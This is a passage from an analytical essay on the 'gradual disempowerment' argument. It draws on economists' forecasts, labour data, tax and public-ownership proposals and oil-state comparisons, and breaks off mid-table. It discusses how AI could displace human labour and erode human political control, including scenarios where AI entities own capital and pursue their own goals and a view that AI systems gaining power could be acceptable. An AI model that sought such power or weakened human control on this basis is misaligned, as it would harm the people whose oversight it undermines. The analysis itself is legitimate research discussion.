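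So the relational sector limits where the first premise applies but doesn't refute it. If customers regard therapy from a human as a different product, AI cannot offer them a cheaper version. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human if the alternative were a tireless team of superhuman experts. Even if they did, the premise could still hold for all the work that produces food, energy and weapons.

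### What the relational sector does for workers' power

A relational worker could earn as much as someone in a weak link and still have much less leverage. A strike by the only people who can repair power lines would cause blackouts, while factories and data centres would keep running through a strike by live musicians. Nurses and teachers fall in between, because families could turn to an AI nurse or teacher that they liked less. Similarly, a government could depend on relational workers' votes but would not need their labour to keep the economy or the army going.

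Their income might also depend on a small number of customers. Patel describes a machine economy that needs nothing from people, alongside a human economy that buys machine-made goods. Suppose workers own no capital, save nothing, and spend 60% of their income on one another's services and 40% on machine-made goods. If the owners of capital spend $100 billion a year on human services, workers earn a total of $250 billion a year. If the owners halve that spending, workers' income also halves, however much they value one another's work.

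Owners of capital may prefer to reinvest their money rather than spend it. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than others, so over time they could come to own most of it. Imas answers that rich industrialists have spent their money on libraries and other things, and that owners will consume more if the return on investment falls. He has no answer to the possibility that a few owners who keep reinvesting could still end up with most of the capital.

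If the relational sector became as large as in Trammell's formula, workers would receive nearly all income and could buy capital, which would leave them much better off than depending on a few rich customers. But Imas warns that a tailor or a teacher may still be selling their labour to owners of capital, and he told Patel, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models." The models can show how much people earn, but not whether they could use that income to influence a government that no longer needed their work.

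The law can also keep people in jobs. Imas notes that clients pay lawyers partly because someone has to hold a licence and take responsibility for the advice. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society reserves for people although machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but the economy would give up a growing share of the output it could have produced.

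Trammell thinks such rules are transitional, because political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the others once they were much more efficient. If he is right, the jobs of judge and lawmaker would be among the worst to lose, since the people in them could reserve other jobs for people. The dispute over the fourth premise is partly about whether a society would keep these rules under that pressure.

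## What economists forecast and what the labour data show

Models of labour's share of income show what AI could do to workers, but seldom by when. The best-known early forecast with a date on it was very low. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared a Nobel prize later that year, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. (Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.)

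Acemoglu estimated the gain from AI for the whole economy using a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. As he explained in Fortune (2024), he expected AI to have a meaningful effect on about 4.6% of American tasks within a decade, and existing studies put the average gain from generative AI at about 14%. The unrounded figures give a total gain of 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. If AI instead affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 6%, about nine times as much.

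Part of Acemoglu's reasoning has dated. He thought physicians, for example, would need much more reliable AI than language models that could write Shakespearean sonnets, which he called gimmicks. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cited the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. But these Federal Reserve economists also found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still looked small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The data are still compatible with a low estimate, though most of the ten years Acemoglu's forecast covers are yet to come.

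He has not become much more bullish. In April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation was only a few years away, according to *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026).

Other economists did change their minds. In a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted, Alex Imas said he had been fairly sceptical until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution changed her mind later, after trying AI agents and finding that she no longer needed to hire students and recent graduates to do basic research.

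### Economists and AI specialists compared

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without a specified pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

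In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

| | Recent value | Economists, all things considered | Economists, rapid progress | AI specialists, rapid progress |
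|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In the rapid scenario, Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is close to true. Yet the median economist who assumes this scenario still expects most adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later, and workers to earn nearly half of what the economy produces. The median forecasts move in the direction of Restrepo's model, in which labour's share falls towards zero, but they are still far from that limit in 2050.

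About half of the fall in the rapid scenario is due to population ageing, not AI. Karger and colleagues compared the rapid forecast of 55.0% with the 59.2% that economists expect if AI progress is slow. Among about 270 million adults, the difference is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs.

To explain why they expected so little change even if machines could do most things, economists most often cited slow adoption, with electrification and personal computers as precedents, and also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had argued the opposite in 2025. If Karger and colleagues are right, more capable AI will not by itself bring economists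 into agreement.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Combining the economists' individual distributions gives a probability of about 14% that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050 if AI progress were rapid. The sample is small, as only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but people willing to spend that long on questions about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

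Some respondents expected rapid progress to make redistribution, such as a universal basic income, politically inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth premise is that people could not count on redistribution once the state no longer needed their work. About 37% of economists supported a basic income of $1,000 a month and 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 48% and 57% of the public. Most economists (72%) supported retraining, which helps only if there are jobs for the retrained workers.

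In shorter polls from 2026, economists were unsure rather than alarmed. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May poll of leading American economists. Almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years, a quarter thought it would not, and fewer than a tenth thought it would. They were more pessimistic about pay, and more than half expected AI to hurt the earning potential of many highly skilled workers. A month later the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. Looking one year ahead, 52% of the economists on an Indeed Hiring Lab panel thought AI would be at least a mild drag on American employment, and 35% expected a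 net gain.

Forecasts of the technology can quickly go out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The following year, Carollo and colleagues cited the Navier-Stokes result, which concerns one of those problems.

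### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published the statement "We Must Act Now". Cunningham, Anton Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. By the time Forbes (2026) covered the statement, nearly 1,800 people had endorsed it.

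The statement is four sentences long. As quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mentioned large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. In the last sentence, printed in full in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people.

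None of the four sentences mentions political influence, but some signatories came closer to the subject in their own remarks. In the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Agrawal said that whether AI raised living standards or concentrated wealth would depend on how people redesigned their political and economic systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for democratic choices rather than leaving the outcome to the market.

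Kulveit and colleagues could sign the request without abandoning any of their claims, but they would question its assumption that policymakers will still have a reason to steer AI in workers' favour.

The signatories also did not have to share a forecast. Acemoglu signed three months after playing down the prospect of rapid automation. His own comment was about redirecting AI to benefit workers and society, which is a reasonable aim however fast automation happens. He has argued for decades that healthy economies and healthy democracies depend on each other, and he applied this to AI in a June interview with Fortune (2026). So at least one prominent signatory was already thinking about political institutions, even though the statement is about the economy.

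### Jason Furman's two posts

In November 2026 Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, published two posts that are at first sight hard to reconcile. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), he estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his council of about 35 did. He had also been a junior member of the council under President Clinton, and he thinks AI could do 95% of that job. (The other 5% included finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, who had spilled something on the old one.)

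Eight days later, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026), he described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large".

The first post describes what AI could do in one office, while the second covers what the whole economy has done with it so far. An office has to reorganise before it can produce the same work with ten people, and the council had not done so. Furman also distinguishes whether AI could replace his staff from whether it should, since junior economists learn by doing the work that AI would take over.

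Furman expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, to be safer than some of the senior economists at his old council. A senior economist there may spend most of the day writing analysis and emailing it to someone, which AI can do. The council's chair, by contrast, spends most of the day briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to people.

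This thought experiment, by someone who knows the office well, extends the first premise from the labour market to government. If Furman is right, a president could get much the same economic advice from about 25 fewer people. The ten who remained might have more influence than before, but the other 25 would no longer be there to object to a bad idea.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson has also produced the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, and follow employment in each group from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until June 2026.

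Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, similar to the hiring freeze in Duvenaud's imagined company. Base pay has changed little. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work.

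The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the results every month. The October 2026 edition showed a deeper decline for exposed young workers and faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

Critics had other explanations from the start. Fortune (2026) lists high interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and a labour market with little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and remains when they leave out technology firms. But they say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they control for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. With their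 fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that also found fewer young people in exposed jobs, but the decline was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. This finding fits poorly with the simplest AI explanation, that firms stop hiring junior workers because AI has replaced them.

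### Pay, productivity and the investment boom

The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected labour's share of American output to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030, or to 52.0% if AI progressed rapidly. The economists expected labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year around 2030, up from 1.9% in 2025, or by 3.2% with rapid AI progress.

If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, employees' share of national income should fall, but an ordinary boom can also lower it. Suppose national income is 100 and employees receive 50. If profits rise by 1 and pay stays the same, employees' share drops to 49.5%, even though no one has lost a job or any income.

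Spending on data centres and their equipment is booming. Furman puts it at about 2.5% of GDP, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects a total of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway or telecommunications booms. The effect on American output has been modest because so much of the equipment is imported. In Furman's simulation, data-centre spending rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher. Including the effect of higher share prices raises the gain to 0.6%. These gains come from extra demand and would occur even if the finished data centres never replaced any workers.

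Productivity growth is no better a test. It could speed up because of AI, because firms work their staff harder in a boom, or because of causes that predate both. The data on young workers are more specific, but a boom can also slow hiring by raising interest rates for everyone else. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after controlling for exposure to interest rates, which is some evidence that AI is the cause. Even so, a temporary shock to entry-level hiring would be much less than a lasting loss of influence.

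The series would say more if they moved together, and especially if they kept moving after the boom had ended:

| | If the cause is an investment boom | If AI is lastingly replacing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' share of income once data-centre spending levels off | Recovers as profits fall back | Keeps falling |
| Hiring in exposed jobs | Young workers catch up | The gap spreads to experienced workers |
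| Productivity and pay | Both follow demand | Productivity keeps rising and pay lags behind |
| Firms that use AI most | Much like their competitors | Reduce their staff first and furthest |

A slump in AI investment would be an informative test of the first row. Meanwhile, a stable labour share would not be very reassuring, because in weak-link models it can rise until machines can do the last remaining tasks.

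Even if researchers found everything in the right-hand column, they would have established only that employers needed fewer people. The labour share could fall in the same way in a country where voters were firmly in charge and the government taxed the profits from AI and paid them out to citizens. To find gradual disempowerment, researchers would also have to check whether, as governments rely less on taxes from wages, voters can still raise taxes on the owners of AI when the owners object, and whether public services get worse for people whose work the state no longer needs.

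## Whether people without wages can keep political power

Retired people have political power without earning wages. They live on savings and pensions, they vote, and politicians are often afraid to cut their benefits. Economists who dispute Kulveit and colleagues' fourth premise think everyone else could do much the same if wages fell, living on returns from capital or payments from the state and voting to protect both.

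Retired people are an encouraging but incomplete example of how people without wages can keep political power. Workers pay for much of what retired people receive, and they support the system partly because they expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, the money would have to come from the owners of machines, who would have less reason to expect to need a pension.

### Who would own the machines

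In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel work out what would happen to inequality if machines could do all work. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when machines complemented workers, so the savings of the rich raised wages and limited inequality. Those savings would no longer have this effect if machines needed no workers.

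Most people would enter such an economy with very little. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all. Many of the others have their wealth in a house, which doesn't help build computers or robots. The fastest-growing firms may also be private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

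Small differences in returns would then compound into large differences in wealth. If one family reinvests everything at 10% a year and another at 8%, the ratio between their fortunes grows more than sixfold in a century. Today the second family's children can catch up by earning good wages. Without wages, a family that spent its capital would have almost no way to earn it back.

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would have to be global because investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, it would take about a decade for the other country to have twice as much of the capital. With returns of 100%, it would take a year. Robot factories could also go to places with no skilled workers,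 and a country that welcomed them might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. In Forethought's interview *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?*, Trammell also discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains of losing track of the parts of this argument, including how easily machines replace workers, who actually pays a tax, and whether countries can coordinate. The parts are worth separating because labour's share could fall to nearly zero in a country that still taxed capital successfully or had already spread ownership of it widely.

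### Taxes that do not depend on wages

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments could tax instead of work. If wages were 5% of national income, even a 100% tax on them would raise only 5% of national income. They would mainly tax consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces.

A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-time tax of t/(1 + t) on existing wealth. For example, a 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on each. When wages disappear, the tax on wealth remains. A constant consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

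This distinction affects which AI taxes make sense. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's use of a chatbot or a cleaning robot, but they would mostly avoid taxing the chips and robots that firms use in production, because taxing those would slow investment. They would also tax rents, which are profits above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as profits from a monopoly or scarce land.

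Consumption taxes stop working if nobody consumes the output. A few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all of it, or AI systems might use it for goals of their own. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on whatever the government takes from it. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest version the best yearly tax is

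tax rate = 1 − β,

where β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. With β at 0.96, the government takes 4% of the AI's capital and output each year, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals.

The best tax rate rises to about 11% if people are less willing to put off consumption while their incomes are growing fast. Suppose the AI starts with capital of 100 that would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 in the first year and lets capital grow by about 15% a year. An 11% tax gives them a little over 13 in the first year, but capital grows by only about 7% a year, and after about fourteen years they receive less each year than they would have under the 4% tax.

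The government in this model wants what is best for people and can collect taxes from an entity that owns everything. These assumptions are reasonable for finding the best tax rate, but the fourth premise is that such a government might not last.

Trammell and Patel have a political reason for preferring to tax capital itself. A flat tax on consumption would pay for transfers but leave ownership as concentrated as before. They argue that only redistributing capital would keep "real power" widely spread.

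### Public ownership

Governments could instead take a stake in AI companies before most of the gains arrive. Korinek and Lockwood list three ways to prepare: sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds; windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits; and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of AI companies. All three work as insurance because they pay out more the more profitable AI turns out to be.

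Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious version in June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. Paying out 5% of the resulting fund each year would come to about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which would help but be far too little to live on.

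The voting rights may matter more than the money. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would harm Americans. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes in companies overlook such civic benefits. But the president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the public's control over the companies would depend on its control over those politicians.

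Public ownership of AI companies is popular for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69% of Americans favour making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026) notes that President Trump also wants AI companies to give something back to the public, but argues that taxing AI would hurt the workers it was supposed to help.

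The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) proposes spending the revenue from an AI tax on a mass employment programme. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, who found that governments should make payments conditional on work only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account, such as social contact or political stability. Public jobs might well provide those benefits, but they would not restore implicit alignment, because a government that creates work to keep people occupied does not depend on what they produce.

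Alaska shows how vulnerable a public dividend can be. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, during a budget shortfall, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, even though Alaskans still had all their political rights. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A government would find it harder to take away shares held in people's own names, but people short of money might sell them. Trammell and Patel suggest that a state without other redistribution might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital.

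### Why the safeguards could fail together

All these schemes need a state that keeps acting for people who no longer work. Trammell and Patel think that a democracy could survive the end of human labour, and that redistribution might become easier for as long as the democracy lasted. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start companies, and that encouragement would no longer matter. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less fair than earned ones.

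They know the historical objection that democracy spread because industry needed workers who could easily organise. They answer that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which many people might still have after they stopped being useful. They compare the problem to physical fitness. Work used to keep people fit, and when it stopped doing so, some of them started going to the gym. Democracy might likewise need deliberate effort once it was no longer a by-product of the economy.

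A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments on Trammell and Patel's essay that human control of a state also depends on people doing its thinking and staffing its army and police, and on the possibility of revolt. AI could weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaced workers, the co-author argued. Weapons that kill people would be little threat to a state that ran on machines, and such a state might start to see its population mainly as a danger.

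That is a strong reply to the idea that people could rely on their capacity for violence, but a weaker one to the comparison with the gym, since voters could still decide to protect democracy for its own sake. Unlike someone going to the gym, however, voters would need the cooperation of a state that gained less and less from giving it.

Kulveit complains of a shell game in which experts in each field expect the solution to come from another. An economist who accepts that wages may collapse expects the state to redistribute income. Someone who studies the state expects democratic values to keep it honest, and someone who studies culture hopes for an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the safeguards they rely on could all fail at the same time.

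If the economy, the state and culture each had a 20% chance of failing people, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8% if the failures were unrelated, but 20% if a single cause made them fail together. Kulveit thinks there is such a cause, because all three need people less as AI improves, and each has to compensate more for the others as they weaken.

Kulveit has also noticed what he calls a flinch, in which clever people follow the argument as far as the economy and then turn to something more familiar, such as whether machines will ever give good massages. Others say that well-aligned AI will solve the problem later. Kulveit replies that a powerful company or government will probably have built that AI, and that weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals. He presents these as personal observations. They aren't evidence that the argument is true, since people also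 change the subject when an argument is bad.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, published the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI both concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

### The assumptions in economists' models

In February 2026 Kulveit extended his complaint to economists' methods in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. An economic model reduces the world to a few quantities, and he argues that the choice of quantities largely determines the model's conclusions. The mathematics is usually right, but it can only show what follows from the economist's assumptions.

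Property is his most relevant example. Owning something often means that a state or company lists the owner's name in a database and that the state will defend the claim, by force if necessary. Taking property rights for granted in a model therefore means assuming something about who governs. The usual division between labour and capital may not hold either, since AI systems can be multiplied like machines but can also learn and make decisions like workers.

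Kulveit also questions whether people would keep wanting the same things. He compares people to five-year-olds, whose parents can often change their wishes just by explaining the consequences. If AI systems could influence adults as easily, voters could keep all their formal rights and use them to support whatever the systems favoured. He suggests that the law might have to protect human minds as it now protects children, which would conflict with models of free and well-informed consumers.

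To show how quickly doubts add up, he imagines a model with ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is then only 0.6%. This calculation requires the assumptions to be independent, but the shell game argument depends on safeguards tending to hold or fail together. If all ten assumptions were either right together or wrong together, the chance would be 60%.

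One commenter on the essay asked for a model whose conclusions fail, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share, for example, seem to hold even if some consumers are AI systems. Kulveit pointed to Acemoglu's 2024 forecast and to Trammell and Patel. Acemoglu's forecast is a poor example, because he was estimating AI's effect on productivity over ten years, with much weaker systems in mind. The criticism of Trammell and Patel is stronger, because they expect the heirs of today's rich to end up owning nearly everything, which requires human owners to keep their property in an economy that AI runs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, likewise complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated.

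An economist who replied to Kulveit agreed with him and blamed academic publishing, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so it is much easier to publish a small change to an old one. Kulveit named Korinek as the main exception. The model by Korinek and Lockwood includes an AI entity that owns capital and consumes, so it answers two of the questions Kulveit wants economists to address, whether AI systems own capital and how they consume. It leaves open his question about what system of government would go with such an economy.

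### Myerson on networkers and caretakers

Roger Myerson, a Nobel-winning economist at the University of Chicago, warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that AI may concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions. He bases his account of jobs and power on the pandemic and the history of machines and doesn't name Kulveit and colleagues, so it is best read as an indirect response. It supports their argument more than it disputes it.

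Myerson distinguishes people who could work from home during the pandemic, whom he calls networkers, from caretakers, who had to go out to work. Networkers receive text, data and images over the internet and use their knowledge to produce new text, data or images that guide other people's decisions. Caretakers look after something local that requires them to be there in person. Networkers seemed to be the lucky ones in 2020, but AI can learn from records of what experts did with the same kind of information, so in principle it could replace anyone whose job can be done remotely.

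Earlier machines made human brains more useful, because motors replaced human muscle and electric circuits carried information over long distances. During the twentieth century, a much larger share of people came to process information for large organisations. Myerson suggests that this growing, highly literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by pushing people out of these jobs and back towards caretaking. It would also make administration cheaper, so organisations could grow while fewer people ran them.

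In effect, Myerson extends Furman's thought experiment about the Council of Economic Advisers to every ministry and head office. The people who lost their jobs would lose both their pay and their knowledge of what the organisation was doing.

The historical part of Myerson's argument, that a large literate middle class may have contributed to democracy, is suggestive at best. India became a democracy when fewer than one in five of its people could read, so such a class cannot be a requirement. Myerson does not claim that it is, and it could still matter more for keeping a democracy than for starting one.

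Myerson also expects AI to discourage education. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people have less reason to spend years acquiring it. Firms have a further reason to invest in AI, because employees they train can ask for higher pay. So he proposes taxing AI and using the money to subsidise education, especially where so many jobs have gone that children might grow up without working adults to learn from.

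Korinek and Lockwood would object to taxing AI that firms use in production if the only purpose were to raise revenue. But their objection leaves out taxes meant to change behaviour, which is partly what Myerson's is for. It is harder to say what the education would be for. A degree might not lead to a networker's job if AI did those jobs better and more cheaply. It could still help citizens judge what their governments were doing, and that would justify the subsidy if the aim were to preserve democracy.

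Myerson's political remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of national institutions. In earlier work on federalism, he argued that elected local governments help democracy because politicians can earn a reputation for serving people there before they seek national office. Local government also suits an economy of caretakers, whose work must still be done in a particular place. It would be a weak counterweight, however, if global companies paid most of the taxes and could move elsewhere. Myerson adds that the countries that adopt AI first will need the most caution.

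In his future, unlike Kulveit and colleagues', a small number of people still run the large organisations. That would be bad for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would lose control only if those few also came to depend on AI for their decisions, or if competitors who handed more decisions to AI drove out the rest.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil. Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it found oil and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when prospectors found a major oil field in its waters in 1969, and it later saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana had only just become independent when geologists found diamonds there in 1967, but it has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the party that had governed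 since independence lost an election and left office.

Research on oil and democracy is divided. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and found that these countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Both results could be true if oil helps existing autocrats stay in power but rarely brings down an established democracy. That would be encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have elections and courts when they faced AI, as Norway did when it found oil.

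But Norway has always needed its people's work. Taxes on their wages and other ordinary taxes cover most public spending, and Norwegians staff the ministries, the army and the oil industry itself. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not that it would survive if nobody needed its citizens' work. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects to copying the funds of Norway and Alaska because AI companies are so unlike the industries that finance those funds. One difference is that oil fields, unlike AI companies, can't move abroad to avoid a tax.

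Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and foreigners do most of the work in private firms. The rulers could probably run much of the economy without their citizens' labour, yet they give citizens public jobs, health care and generous benefits. This counts against the idea that a state neglects people as soon as it no longer needs their work. But the citizens have little political power, since they cannot vote their rulers out.

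The foreign workers are also a difficult case for the third premise. Both economies would stop without them, but they have fewer rights than the citizens. Employers can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who organise. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work without losing everything. Implicit alignment must therefore have depended partly on rights that workers had already won, so those rights matter more than the first three premises suggest.

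None of these countries has had an army or a police force that could do without people. A ruler who shares oil money is partly buying the loyalty of citizens who might otherwise rebel, and AI could make that loyalty less valuable. (Whether people could organise in time is a separate question.)

### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Some readers accept that humanity may lose most of its relative power but deny that this has to be a catastrophe. An early response to Kulveit and colleagues compared people to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but the economy grew, most other people gained, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. If AI systems took a growing share of power peacefully and lawfully, people could likewise keep their property, trade with them and live well.

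A shrinking share of wealth does not by itself make people poorer. Suppose people and AI systems each start with wealth of 50. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, after fifty years people have about 570 and AI systems about 5,900. Humanity's share has fallen from half to about 9%, but people are more than eleven times richer. They could still lose out if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

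People without wages would need the law to protect their property. Those who expect it to do so point out that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of robbery or murder. Critics reply that chimpanzees could never have set up laws to keep humans out of their forests. The critics' argument is stronger. Human laws protect individuals partly because the people who enforce them want the same protection for themselves. Chimpanzees have some legal protection now, but only because people decided to grant it.

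Aristocrats survived their relative decline only where those who took power continued to respect their property rights. Many British landowners kept their estates for generations after they had lost control of government, while Russian nobles lost their estates within months of the October Revolution.

Another argument, which is moral and does not depend on people's wealth, is that AI systems might have experiences and interests that count. Korinek and Lockwood give no weight to the goals of the AI entity in their model, a natural choice for economists designing taxes for human benefit. Someone who thinks that all sentient beings matter equally would want to know whether the entity was sentient before accepting that choice. On this view, a world that AI systems mostly ran could be good if they flourished and treated people decently. Someone who holds this view could accept Kulveit and colleagues'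 first five premises, and even agree that the change would be permanent, but reject the sixth premise's claim that it would be an existential catastrophe.

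## Whether slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt

Economists mostly ask what happens to people once AI can do their work cheaply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on how long firms, professions and governments would take to hand that work over, and they predict it would take decades. They also expect people to stay in control throughout, because more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. Both forecasts bear on the second premise of the gradual disempowerment argument, that competition makes institutions adopt AI.

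### A speed limit at each stage

Each of the four stages in Narayanan's slides, from new methods to people's adaptation, has its own measure and its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
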